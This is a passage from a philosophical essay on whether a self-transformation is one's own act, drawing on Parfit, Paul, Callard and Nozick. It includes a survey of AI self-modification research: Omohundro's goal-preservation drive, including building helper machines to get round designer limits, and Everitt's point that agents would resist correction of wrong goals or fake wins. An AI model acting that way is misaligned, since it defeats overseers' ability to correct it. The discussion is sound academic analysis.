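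Normally, the person who receives a promise can cancel it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, then orders them to retreat. The troops should retreat despite the first order. Someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes can refuse when the friend begs for them, but that is because addiction clouds the friend's judgement, whereas the Russian's judgement is clear. Parfit thinks the Russian's wife can still regard herself as bound if she thinks of her promise as one she made to the young man, who is no longer there to release her.

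The Russian foresaw the loss of his ideals and took precautions against its effects, but his foresight didn't make the loss his own act. On the agency form of the view, understanding therefore can't be sufficient, though it may still be necessary. Whether the loss is his own act also depends on how it comes about. If comfort and dull company wear his ideals away, the change happens to him, but if he spends years reading about land reform and concludes that giving away estates would leave the peasants worse off, he has changed his mind. It is odd to say that he had no part in that change just because he once tried to prevent it. The young man's opposition shows that he didn't endorse the change, but it can still be the middle-aged man's own act.

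### Choosing in order to find out

The Russian knew what he was afraid of, but L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that before some changes a person can't know what the result will be like or what she will then value. Tasting a durian for the first time teaches someone what it is like, which on Paul's view she couldn't have learned in any other way. Other experiences also change what a person most cares about. Having a child can do both. In Paul's imaginary example, becoming a vampire would also do both, since a human who shudders at the thought of blood can't tell what it would be like to long for it.

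This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to choose her future authentically. Bailey (2023), in *What must be lost*, reads Paul as saying that we want such choices to make perfect sense to us. To choose well in this way, a person has to grasp for herself what a possible future would be worth to her, given what she cares about. This requires knowing what that future would be like, and on Paul's account she can know this only if she has had an experience of the same kind. So she can't choose a first transformation authentically by the usual method of imagining it and asking whether she would like it. Some critics deny that inexperience leaves people so ignorant. Others doubt that being true to oneself requires knowing in advance what the chosen future will be like.

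Paul proposes choosing for a different reason. People value discovery for its own sake, and a woman can decide to have a child because she wants to find out what it is like to be a parent and who she will become as one. She knows enough to make this choice, because she only needs to know that she will learn something she can't learn any other way. If she doesn't want to find out, she can choose not to have a child.

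The proposal fits the agency form better than it might seem to, because it gives the person a description under which she understands the change. Vera could press the switch out of curiosity about who she would be in the morning. Carrying out that experiment would be her own act, although losing her loyalty to her brother still wouldn't be. But a desire for discovery doesn't give her a reason to prefer one transformation to another, since addiction or becoming a cynical landowner would also teach most people something new. A person who avoids heroin without knowing what it is like rightly relies on what others have told her about it. If she uses such knowledge to rule out bad transformations, there seems to be no reason she shouldn't also use it to choose among the rest.

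Discovery also has risks. Paul (2021), in *The Paradox of Empathy*, argues that a commitment to truth requires being open to evidence against one's current beliefs, but that this truism becomes a paradox when a transformative change could corrupt one's mind. The young Russian closes his mind in advance to protect it, but he can't be sure whether he is protecting it from corruption or from learning that he was wrong.

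### What one can no longer see

On Paul's account, a person who has lived with an outlook keeps the knowledge of what it was like, so a woman who had been a vampire and was human again would know what she was choosing if someone offered her a second bite. Bailey argues that this is too optimistic. She focuses on what she calls a sensibility, a person's emotional orientation to the world, which affects what they find beautiful, funny or outrageous.

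As a child Bailey adored rococo art, with its gilding and frills. She now loves only symmetry and stark forms. A change like this can distort someone's memory of an old enthusiasm, because people tend to fill in memories of past feelings from their present outlook. But Bailey is more interested in a loss that can occur even when the memory is accurate. She may remember how strongly she admired Fragonard's painting *The Swing*, and how the admiration felt, and still be unable to see the painting as beautiful. To do so, she would have to attend to its frilliness and find it wonderful, but the frilliness now immediately strikes her as awful, so her old admiration is no longer intelligible to her.

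Not every change of sensibility has this effect. Someone who moves between two social circles may keep a different sense of humour for each. The loss is also no great misfortune if the old response was a mistake. But Bailey points out that a person can still believe her earlier taste was better. She might think that she was right about the frills and is now a dullard, yet no longer be able to see what was right about them. If it matters to people that their feelings respond to what is really valuable, then they can fail to grasp the worth of an outlook they once had. Bailey concludes that if Paul's problem is real, it arises whenever someone is about to become different, even if she would be returning to what she was.

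This affects the case where Vera's change is abrupt and understood. Her successor can use Vera's careful notes to explain how angry the old Vera was and why, but when the successor thinks about the day of the sentence, she sees a routine case. This resembles the lack of empathic access that Schechtman described, but here it limits what the successor can understand, not whether the past belongs to her. Vera had the opposite difficulty the night before the change, because she couldn't see prisons merely as a way to reduce crime. No one ever grasps both outlooks from the inside at once. When the change is gradual and understood, Vera can grasp each week's outlook along with the next, but by the end she may no longer grasp the first.

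The agency form would therefore be too strong if it required her to grasp both. In that case, hardly anyone who has undergone a deep change of taste or values would count as having brought it about. No one could deliberately learn to love something, yet people seem to do so all the time.

### Learning to love string quartets

Tomas is forty and finds string quartets dull. His sister loves them, and he suspects he is missing something. He signs up for an evening class that meets every Thursday for a year.

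On Paul's account, Tomas doesn't know what it would be like to love quartets, so he can't compare a future of Haydn with a future of football by imagining both. His sister's assurance that he'd love them doesn't give him that knowledge. He can reasonably join the class to find out what loving them is like, and if that is why he joins, his choice is authentic. But this account mainly covers his decision to join. In the third week he is bored and has to decide whether to listen to the slow movement again. His interest in discovery gives him a reason to continue, but it doesn't much help him work out what to listen for.

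Agnes Callard is more concerned with the weeks after he signs up. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people can work towards values they only partly grasp. Tomas has noticed that one passage he disliked in September now seems to be leading somewhere. He senses something good in it but can't say what. Callard calls such a person's reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value he can't yet fully appreciate. One side of these reasons is whatever appeals to Tomas now, such as pleasing his teacher or having something to talk about with his sister. The other is the value of the music itself, which he knows he doesn't yet see properly. Pretending to love quartets could satisfy him if he wanted only to please his teacher, but because he aspires to love them, he would feel that pretending wasn't enough.

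Callard's account also helps with the paradox that Cushing found in self-creation. If Tomas's new values merely followed from his old ones, he wouldn't have gained anything new. If they didn't, it is hard to see how he could have given them to himself. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard. Tomas tries to live up to someone he isn't yet, and he corrects his efforts as he comes to understand that person better. In a blog post on aspiration, thiagovscoelho (2023) explains that people can be responsible for their own development because they have to work to appreciate the values they are pursuing. Someone who acquires new values in this way becomes a different person in an ethical sense, whatever one thinks about the metaphysical sense, though Tomas plainly survives the change.

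Paul and Callard agree that Tomas can't fully understand in advance what he will come to value. Callard's account suits the agency form better because it makes understanding part of what he does over the year, so he doesn't need all of it at the start. If he instead took a pill and woke up loving quartets, Korsgaard would apparently count the change as his own doing, since he wanted to love them. On Callard's account, the pill replaces the work that would have made the new value his achievement. Both descriptions seem right. Taking the pill makes the change his own act, but he deserves less credit for his new taste and may be less able to explain what he hears in the music.

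Aspiring to a value doesn't guarantee that the value is real. A recruit to a cult may also start with an inkling, trust a teacher and find that the doctrine means more to him every month, even if the doctrine is false. But unless the cult drugged him or kept him from thinking, his growing appreciation shows that the change was partly his own work, so it is harder for him to say afterwards that it merely happened to him.

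### How much an agent has to know

The agency form is most defensible as a modest demand. It requires an agent to know what will change in the parts of herself she would mind losing, and to accept the change for reasons she has at the time. Those reasons can be partial and tentative, like those of Tomas, but they can't just be the approval she expects to feel afterwards. She doesn't have to know how the modification works. People who take antidepressants to feel less miserable can be acting for that purpose, even though few of them know how the drugs work. Nor does she have to know what the result will be like from the inside, since for a deep change she often can't.

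How much a person has to know in advance depends on whether she can follow the change and stop it. Tomas began with only an inkling, but he could find out more every Thursday for a year and could have given up after any of them. Vera's change is abrupt, so everything that makes it her own act has to be in place when she presses the switch. Suppose she has learned from her months of study that she will stop caring about prisoners for their own sake, and she goes ahead because she thinks the work matters more than her feelings about it. Then she has ended that concern herself, though she may have been wrong to do it. If she has only asked to be better at her work, she hasn't ended the concern herself. The same would be true if the device took ten years instead of one night and she never used that time to find out what it was changing.

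On this view, authorship is a matter of degree, and some parts of a single change can be more the agent's own than others. This seems true of ordinary changes too. A woman who trains as a surgeon means to become skilful and decisive, but she may also become impatient with her children, which she neither wanted nor foresaw. The decisiveness is more her own doing than the impatience, though she can start to take charge of the impatience once her children point it out.

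### Taking someone else's word

Some changes are too complicated for the person who will undergo them to study, so she may want to leave the matter to someone she trusts. By Paul's standard, a choice made this way isn't fully authentic. Even if a seer or a close friend correctly tells her that a new life would fulfil her deepest hopes, she hasn't seen for herself how that life fits what she cares about. But if relying on other people's word always kept a change from being one's own act, hardly anyone's medical treatment would count as their own act.

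Whether the change is Vera's own act depends largely on what the other person tells her. Suppose her friend Ines, who understands the device, tells Vera that it will make her calmer and that she'll stop caring about prisoners except as a means to reducing crime. Vera can't check this, but she believes it and agrees. She knows what she is agreeing to, though only from Ines, so the change is her own act under that description.

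Suppose that Ines can't explain the change, or that Vera doesn't want to hear the details. Ines says only that Vera would accept it if she understood, and Vera tells her to go ahead. This is like giving someone power of attorney. If a woman authorises her brother to manage her affairs while she is abroad, including selling her house, a sale binds her even though she didn't choose the buyer or agree the price. But if he gives the house to a friend, she can say that she never authorised that. Vera can likewise authorise a change that she can't follow. The choice to rely on Ines is her own act, and she has to live with whatever falls within the permission she gave, but Ines chose the particular change.

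For this to be real authorisation, Vera needs some idea of the limits of what she is permitting, and grounds for trusting Ines that are good by her present standards. Years of watching Ines respect what matters to her would give her such grounds, but the prospect of her successor thanking Ines would not, for the same reason that installed contentment can't justify the change. Tomas can start with less, because his trust in his teacher is provisional and every few weeks he hears a little more for himself. Vera will have no such chance to check on Ines. She had even weaker grounds for trust when she gave the device her vague instruction, because she had no reason to think it could tell which of her concerns she would refuse to give up. Theorists of artificial agents have tried to say exactly when trust in a successor is justified, but their proposals don't make the successor's choices the predecessor's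 own.

An agent can also guard against change by trusting someone else. The young Russian gave his wife the power to refuse on his behalf, and Vera could give Ines a similar veto. Vera could leave every detail of the device to Ines on the condition that it never changes Vera's loyalty to her brother. The resulting changes would then have Vera's authority even if she understood none of them. If the device ended that loyalty anyway, Vera would have survived the loss, but neither she nor anyone acting for her would have chosen it.

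## The view that stable goals and justified trust are enough

An artificial agent that can rewrite its own program faces a decision like Vera's about Ines, because it has to judge whether to hand its future to something it can't fully check. Researchers who study such agents mathematically want to know whether the successor will serve the present agent's goals. They seldom ask whether it will be the same agent, and most of their theory works equally well if the successor is a separate machine. On the view that grows out of this work, an agent keeps what it has reason to keep as long as its goals stay stable and it can justify its trust in whatever will pursue them next.

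### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that nearly any advanced goal-seeking system will tend to improve itself, model its own workings and make its goals explicit, unless its designers counteract these tendencies. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a chess-playing robot. A faster algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to install one. But a rewrite that slightly altered its goals could spoil every later game. The robot therefore has a reason to study itself in detail before changing its own code, and to write its goals down clearly, since later versions will also rewrite themselves and will need to know what to preserve.

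The robot has only a practical reason for self-knowledge. It protects its goal because changing that goal would usually be a bad way to achieve the original one, just as someone who loves books would not take a pill that made her want to burn them.

Omohundro doubts that designers could stop such a robot by making it averse to changing its own code. The robot might build another machine to do the computations it won't do itself. If its only goal is for certain chess games to be won, a helper that plays better is as useful as a better version of itself.

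Omohundro gives three exceptions to goal preservation. A system might, perversely, value the time its stored utility function spends at zero, and it could then do best by overwriting that function. A system short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. And a system in conflict with others might give itself a real desire for costly revenge and let its rivals see it, to deter them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds cases of hardship. A very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated one might accept new goals that keep part of the old ones if the alternative is destruction. In all these cases, the change serves the goals the system already has.

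### Three ways of valuing a change

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's informal argument into theorems and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way. Besides ignorant and realistic agents, they consider "hedonistic" agents, which judge each future moment by the goals they will have then.

All three agents value an action by the same kind of formula:

value = expected [ *u* + *γV* ]

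Here *u* is the utility of the next step, between 0 and 1, and *V* is the value of everything after it. The discount factor *γ*, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The agents differ in which utility function gives *u* and which policy they assume will choose the later actions.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command would replace its utility function with one that always equals 1. Suppose the program's current utility function gives it an average score of 0.6 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying. Let the discount factor *γ* be 0.9, so that a constant score of *x* per step adds up to 10*x*. Suppose the program makes the same good move now whether or not it types the command.

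| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes later moves come from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future goal | its present plan | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present goal | the new policy | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic program switches because it will then score 1 at every step. The ignorant program is indifferent because it assumes it will keep trying to win either way, so it might pick at random and ruin itself. The realistic program expects 0.6 now and 0.1 at each later step, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so it keeps its goal.

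The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original goal. To prove this, suppose the agent's current policy is optimal and it is considering a new one that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. Since the agent gives every possible observation some probability, the new policy has a lower expected value than one that always acts optimally, so the agent won't choose it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each one after it.

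The theorem covers only the history that actually unfolds, so the agent may adopt a policy that would act badly in situations it will never reach. *Model-based Utility Functions* had already proved a weaker result for an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains by doing so. The later theorem allows the agent to break ties in any way.

A change that is harmless by an agent's present goals may still be bad. If designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its goals gradually, it might freeze the ones it started with, because further learning would only lead it away from them. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board to show victories it hasn't won.

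The theorem's guarantee also fails for agents that make mistakes because their rationality is bounded, as *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows. If an agent picks a slightly worse successor, that successor is also slightly worse at choosing the next one. If each successor performed only 98 per cent as well as its predecessor, the hundredth would perform about 13 per cent as well as the original.

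### Proof before change

One way to avoid such mistakes is to demand a proof before every change, as the Gödel machine does. In Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), the machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, which may be a poor one, and a routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, any available information about its environment, and its utility function, which accounts for the resources that computing uses. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that running it now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is.

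The machine compares each rewrite with keeping its current code and continuing to search, so it doesn't simply adopt the first improvement it finds. Suppose its current routine would earn 100 points if the search stopped, and a rewrite would raise this to 110. If another day of searching would lead to a rewrite worth a net 130 points, the machine can't correctly prove that adopting the first rewrite is better than waiting. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls its rewrites globally optimal, relative to its resources and its original way of searching for proofs.

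A rewrite may even replace the proof searcher, so the successor might work in a completely different way and never prove anything again.

The machine has to pass over every change it can't prove is an improvement. Some of these changes will be real improvements, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Others will have proofs too long for it to find. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, since people can't do much either if no proof exists. But people often act sensibly without proof. Doctors prescribe medicines that have done well in trials, although nobody could derive the benefit from axioms.

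*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that a proof about the outside world also depends on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation that starts from the same assumptions. Proof is still useful, because a machine can be far more certain of what its own code will do than of the weather, and some of the worst accidents in self-modification would come from errors in code. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring programs that can inspect and change themselves to attach a proof to each modification. Programmers could then prove properties of the whole system even though it can change while it runs.

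### A successor one can't predict

An agent trying to prove that a more capable successor will act well can't predict the successor's choices, just as a weaker chess player can't predict a stronger player's moves. According to Vinge's principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the agent usually has to approve the successor's design before it knows what the successor will choose.

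The Alignment Forum's entry *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was good at it. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (2015) studies how an agent could reason reliably in this way about future versions of itself, even if they are much more intelligent.

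In a formal proof, the successor's actions appear only in general statements. A program that controls a dam, for example, would try to prove that whenever its successor opens any gate, the valley will stay dry. It wouldn't try to prove that the successor will open the north gate on Tuesday and that the valley will stay dry. A general proof could cover a million decisions without describing any of them individually.

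### The Löbian obstacle

Proofs of this kind run into a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013). Suppose that the dam program opens a gate only when it has proved, in a formal system *T*, that doing so is safe. It is thinking of handing over to a faster successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. Let □φ mean that *T* proves the statement φ. The program can try to reason as follows:

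1. The successor will open a gate only if □(opening it is safe).
2. If □(opening it is safe), then opening it is safe.
3. So any gate the successor opens will be safe to open.

The first step follows from the successor's design. The second is that *T*'s proofs about gates are correct, which seems hard to deny for a program that relies on those proofs itself. But by a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955, *T* can prove "if □φ, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. So the program can take the second step only for gates that it can already prove safe. To approve of the successor for every gate it might open, the program would need to have proved in advance that every gate is safe, which would leave the successor nothing to decide.

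Löb's proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself and is equivalent in *T* to "if □*L*, then φ". Suppose *T* proves "if □φ, then φ".

1. *T* can reason that if □*L*, then □(if □*L*, then φ), because that is what *L* amounts to.
2. If □*L*, then also □□*L*, because *T* can check its own proofs.
3. Putting these together, if □*L*, then □φ.
4. By the supposition, if □φ, then φ. So if □*L*, then φ.
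5. The last statement is equivalent to *L* itself, so *T* has proved *L*.
6. Since *T* has proved *L*, it can also prove □*L*, and from this and the fourth step it proves φ.

If *T* could prove that all its own proofs were correct, this argument would work for every φ, including "0 = 1", and *T* would be inconsistent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. It would have the same trouble approving of an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle doesn't come from the successor's superior intelligence or any difference in its goals.

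The proof requires only that *L* can be constructed in *T*, that *T* supports inferences about what it can prove, and that whenever *T* proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in *T*. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief meet the same conditions, so they become inconsistent once they allow sentences like *L*. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

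An obvious way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. Starting from a system *T*₀, we can define *T*₁ as *T*₀ plus axioms saying that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, define *T*₂ from *T*₁ in the same way, and so on. A program that uses *T*₅ can approve of a successor that uses *T*₄, which can approve of one that uses *T*₃. After five replacements the successor uses *T*₀ and can't approve of any further successor in this way. Starting higher delays this but doesn't prevent it. Even a program whose system included every *T*ₙ would have to pick a particular one for its successor. If it picked *T*₁₀₀₀, its successors would reach *T*₀ after a thousand more replacements. Each successor would also be able to prove less than the one before, which is odd for a process of self-improvement.

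The failure of this scheme doesn't mean that every chain of justified trust must end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two constructions of an infinite series of agents in which each agent can prove that activating the next is right, and no agent's ability to prove things falls below a level set at the start. *Paradoxes of rational agency* considers limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a research plan for this field, prefers research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm beneath an otherwise powerful AI. Part of the system would then stay the same through every change, though Goertzel and Omohundro both expect capable systems to find ways around parts they can't alter.

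### Trust without certainty

People trust their future judgement without believing that they will never be wrong. A doctor who expects to know more after another ten years of practice can defer to what she will think then, while still expecting to make some mistakes. The Löbian obstacle arises for agents that demand proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but that he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors.

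"Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, supplies part of what was missing. It describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove or refute them. The probabilities behave like market prices, and the reasoner has to set them so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is a form of self-trust. On the supposition that it will give some claim a probability above 0.7 next year, the reasoner now gives that claim a probability of roughly 0.7 or more. It can do this without knowing which claims it will come to believe or why, as Vinge's principle requires.

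This result covers less than an agent needs before it changes itself. It is about the long run, and the reasoner's early probabilities can be almost anything. The reasoner trusts later stages of the same reasoning process, and that trust doesn't automatically extend to a rewritten program. The trust also covers a successor's beliefs but not what it will do with them, so a successor could have excellent judgement about which gates are safe and still want to flood the valley.

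Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of an agent's choices. They treat an agent over time as a collection of "agent-moments", each of which is the agent at a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier agent-moments trust later ones with respect to changes that could remove those properties. The properties then repeat over time, like tiles across a floor.

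Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever response an agent would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the agent's rewards depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. The proof is easy, because for any plan that involves self-modification, a plan without it produces the same outward behaviour. But this agent makes no later decisions that it would need to trust, so the theorem has little to do with Vinge's principle.

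In another version, the agent decides how to respond to each situation as it comes, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. It knows it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *q* to its other choice being green, pressing green has an expected value of $10*q* and pressing red $5(1 − *q*). If *q* is below one third, it presses red. It may do so both times and get $5 instead of $10, which gives an agent like this a reason to modify itself.

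The most interesting theorem of Demski and colleagues assumes that the agent doesn't face this sort of trap. The agent knows that its later choices will follow from the same decision rule, but it doesn't have to know what they will be. Given this and some further assumptions, the agent won't strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

The further assumptions are strong. Each modification may change only one response and can't trigger others. The agent must also rate its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew which choice was best, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. They hoped to replace this assumption with ideas from logical induction, but hadn't yet found a version of their decision theory that worked well with logical induction. The unsigned essay *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*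 relaxes the assumption a little. It argues that if the agent underestimates its later choice by at most some amount, no self-modification will look better than the alternatives by more than that amount. It is still an open question whether the error shrinks as the agent learns.

Demski and colleagues expect even better theorems to have some limits. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change to itself is, because the consequences never end and it will only ever have seen some of them.

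### What the agent has to know

On all these accounts, an agent needs some knowledge of its successor before it can reasonably change itself, but the knowledge is abstract. It has to know what the successor will aim at, or at least how the successor's conduct will score by its own present goals. It also needs grounds for thinking that the successor will reason well. It doesn't have to know what the successor will do on a given day, and it needs none of the sympathy that Schechtman once required. Goertzel's continuity of self demands a detailed forecast of each step, whereas the formal theories would allow an enormous leap if the agent could prove the right general facts about where it led. (His metagoals are closer to these theories, though they restrict how goals change and need not keep them fixed.)

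An agent can also preserve its goals by luck, as the ignorant chess program might, so the theorems support only the claim that an agent must understand a change to itself to make it prudently. They don't show that the agent must understand the change to survive it, and they do little to settle whether the change is its own act.

If Vera decided like a realistic agent, she would judge all four successors by what they would do for prisoners. Suppose she expects to win decent conditions for 1,000 prisoners if she stays as she is. Her calm successor would win them for 1,500 if decent prisons reduce crime, and for none if they don't. Vera should then switch on the device only if she thinks the chance that decent prisons reduce crime is more than two thirds, since 1,500 × ⅔ = 1,000. To decide, she needs to know something about criminology and about how her successor will respond to evidence, but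 she doesn't need to know what it is like to be calm.

This calculation is the same whether the change takes a night or ten years. Being able to stop a slow change protects Vera less than it might seem to, because in the fifth year she will decide whether to stop by the goals she has then. A realistic agent takes this into account from the start. If Vera can foresee that each small adjustment will leave her willing to accept the next, she has to count the whole series against the first step.

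The theories also assume that the successor can still understand the goal, but it may not if the modification changes the concepts used to state the goal.

### Same goals, different agents

Stable goals are a poor guide to whether the successor is the same agent. Suppose Vera dies in a car crash, and a woman she never met happens to want exactly what Vera wanted, with the same priorities. Vera has not survived, even though her goals have. Adding justified trust doesn't change this. If Vera had instead known the woman for years and had every reason to trust her with the campaign, the woman still wouldn't be Vera. Demski and colleagues apply their notion of trust to people who rely on AI systems and to AI systems that leave decisions to people, and nobody would say that the two parties in such a case are one agent.

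Requiring that the successor's goals come from the agent's own would not ensure that the agent survives. Vera might have converted the stranger with a speech, or brought up a daughter to share her aims, and she would still be dead after the crash. To exclude these cases, the defender would also have to require continuity of memories, intentions and character traits, and the account of survival would then rest mostly on psychological continuity.

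Stable goals aren't necessary for survival either. Few adults want what they wanted at four. The young Russian in Parfit's example expects to lose his ideals and would prevent this if he could, so by Demski's definition he doesn't trust his later self. Yet on most views he is still the man who grows old on the estate. A defender might answer that some very general goal, such as living well, lasts throughout his life, but he shares that goal with nearly everyone, so it can't distinguish him from his neighbours.

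The view is more convincing as an account of what matters in survival. A program whose only goal is that certain chess games be won has no reason to mind being replaced by another program that wins them. Vera's work for prisoners is partly like this, since she would rather the campaign succeed without her than fail with her. But she also wants to see her brother again, and sending a trustworthy colleague to see him wouldn't satisfy her.

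A utility function could include a wish like that, but someone would first have to say which future person's visit counts as hers. Everitt and colleagues assume that one sequence of actions and observations belongs to the agent, however much its program changes, so they don't need to settle this. Demski and colleagues likewise start from moments that "we group together into a single identity". If a chess program's goal were to win the games itself, it would need a criterion for which later programs count as itself before it could work out whether rewriting its code would help.

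## The view that a changing agent may set its own standard of sameness

A chess program whose goal is to win its games itself could store its criterion for "itself" as a line of code and rewrite that line like any other. After a drastic change, it could still meet its own criterion for being the same program, because it could have changed the criterion too. People can do this to a limited extent. A woman who once thought of herself mainly as a daughter may come to think of herself mainly as a doctor, and she will then use the standard that comes with her new view of herself to judge whether she is still the same person.

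Some philosophers think that a self partly determines what counts as remaining the same self. But an agent who sets her own standard may only be confusing what she cares about with what she is. These philosophers also have to explain which standard applies when the standard itself changes.

### The closest continuer

Nozick (1981), in *Philosophical Explanations*, proposed that a later thing is the same as an earlier one only if it is the earlier one's closest continuer. A continuer's properties must result from the earlier thing's properties, so exact resemblance isn't enough. If molecules in a distant galaxy happened to form a perfect copy of a dying man, the copy wouldn't continue him, because nothing about him produced it. The closest continuer must be closer than any rival and also close enough to count as the same thing, and how close is enough depends on the kind of thing.

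Nozick applied this to the ship of Theseus. Sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the originals is left, and someone reassembles the old planks into a second ship. The repaired ship has an unbroken history, while the reassembled one has the original planks. If history and planks count equally, the ships tie and neither is the original, although either would have been if the other had never existed.

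Bernard Williams found this hard to accept for people. In his review of the book for The New York Review of Books, he asked how his reason to fear for some future person could depend on whether someone with a better claim to be him had been killed. By contrast, in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Slors (2004) reads the theory as a serious metaphysical one on which identity depends partly on external facts, and denies that it makes "person" a merely practical notion.

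Nozick left open which respects count towards closeness, and how much each counts. With ships, people can settle a hard case by sharpening their concept of a ship. He noted that nobody is willing to settle the question of their own survival this way, yet he gave the self a large part in determining which respects count for its own closeness. The two claims are compatible if what a person cares about gives some respects more weight than others, and the facts then determine which future being is closest, so that she doesn't simply declare that some future being is her.

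### Choosing the weights

Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, explains how Nozick thought a self sets its own standard of sameness. A self begins with a mental act that refers to itself, as when a person thinks "me". The act groups other things with itself, such as a body, some memories and some projects, by how close they are to it in certain respects. Later acts do the same and take in the earlier selves. They usually give each respect the same weight as before, much as courts follow precedent, but precedent doesn't strictly bind them. Barrette calls a grouping revolutionary when it uses entirely new respects. His examples include Saul, who persecuted Christians before he became an apostle, and Malcolm X, who went from petty crime to leading a political movement.

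Suppose Vera gives her commitments 70 per cent of the weight and her knowledge and skills 30 per cent, and counts a continuer as close enough if it scores at least 0.5. Her successor keeps a tenth of the commitments and nine tenths of the knowledge and skills. By Vera's standard, the successor scores 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, so she isn't Vera. The successor cares more about being useful, and gives commitments 20 per cent of the weight and knowledge and skills 80 per cent. By the successor's standard, she scores 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so she is Vera. Identity is symmetric, so Vera and her successor can't both be right unless identity is relative to a standard.

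A similar conflict can arise between two people who exist at the same time. Coburn (1985), in *Personal Identity Revisited*, imagines that a man called George has two sufficiently close continuers in different parts of the galaxy. Each uses a measure of closeness by which he is George and the other isn't. Coburn thinks that on Nozick's theory there would presumably be no fact of the matter about which of them is George.

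When Vera changes gradually, whether she survives also depends on how one traces a person through time. Nozick considered following the closest continuer from each moment to the next, and also comparing every later stage with the original. Vera survives under the first method, because each week's woman is very close to the previous week's by either week's weights. She doesn't survive if every later stage is compared with the original Vera by the original weights.

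Oddly, this would allow the identity form of the understanding requirement to be true of some people and false of others. If a woman cared so much about knowing what she is becoming that she gave this most of the weight, no successor who had lost track of the changes would be close enough to be her. The requirement would still be false of a neighbour who gave understanding no weight.

### Limits on the choice

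Nozick thought there were limits on how people could define themselves. A chosen self must still be a continuer of the earlier self, so nobody can become Napoleon by giving Napoleon's qualities a heavy weight. Society also discourages very strange or dangerous ways of drawing the self's boundary by threatening punishment or confinement. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, adds that people get the concept of a person from outside themselves, and that its rules don't allow anyone to define herself as a number, for example.

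Barrette thinks these limits are too weak, since social pressure doesn't help someone whose society is itself dangerous or strange. A recruit programmed by a cult will look back on her earlier life as an error. A mentally ill man who believes he is Jesus may regard his earlier, sane self as himself before the revelation. In both cases, the person approves of the change by a standard that the change produced.

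Barrette's remedy is that a radical change preserves a person to the extent that it makes her more valuable, in Nozick's sense of bringing more diversity into a significant unity. On this view, an alcoholic who imagines what sobriety could be worth and chooses it remains himself, but one whom a hypnotist makes prefer sobriety does not. This is hard to believe as a claim about numerical identity. The hypnotised man could complain about what the hypnotist did to him. And if changes for the worse tended to end a person, someone who became cruel would be partly innocent of what he did afterwards.

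Parfit objects to the words "close enough". Nozick's view seems to require a line somewhere on the Combined Spectrum, between Parfit and the replica of Garbo, at which concern for the resulting person suddenly drops. Parfit thought it irrational to care so much about a few cells and one small psychological change. Cooper replies that each person may draw the line for herself, because she has a pressing reason to draw it somewhere and it doesn't matter if her choice looks arbitrary to others.

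That reply is reasonable about concern, since Vera may decide not to regard anyone without her loyalty as a continuation of what she values. It works less well for survival, because someone afraid of dying could lower the threshold until almost anyone counted as the same person. Nozick's causal condition would exclude strangers, but it would still allow a successor who had inherited only a trivial preference from her.

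### A system that changes its own distinctions

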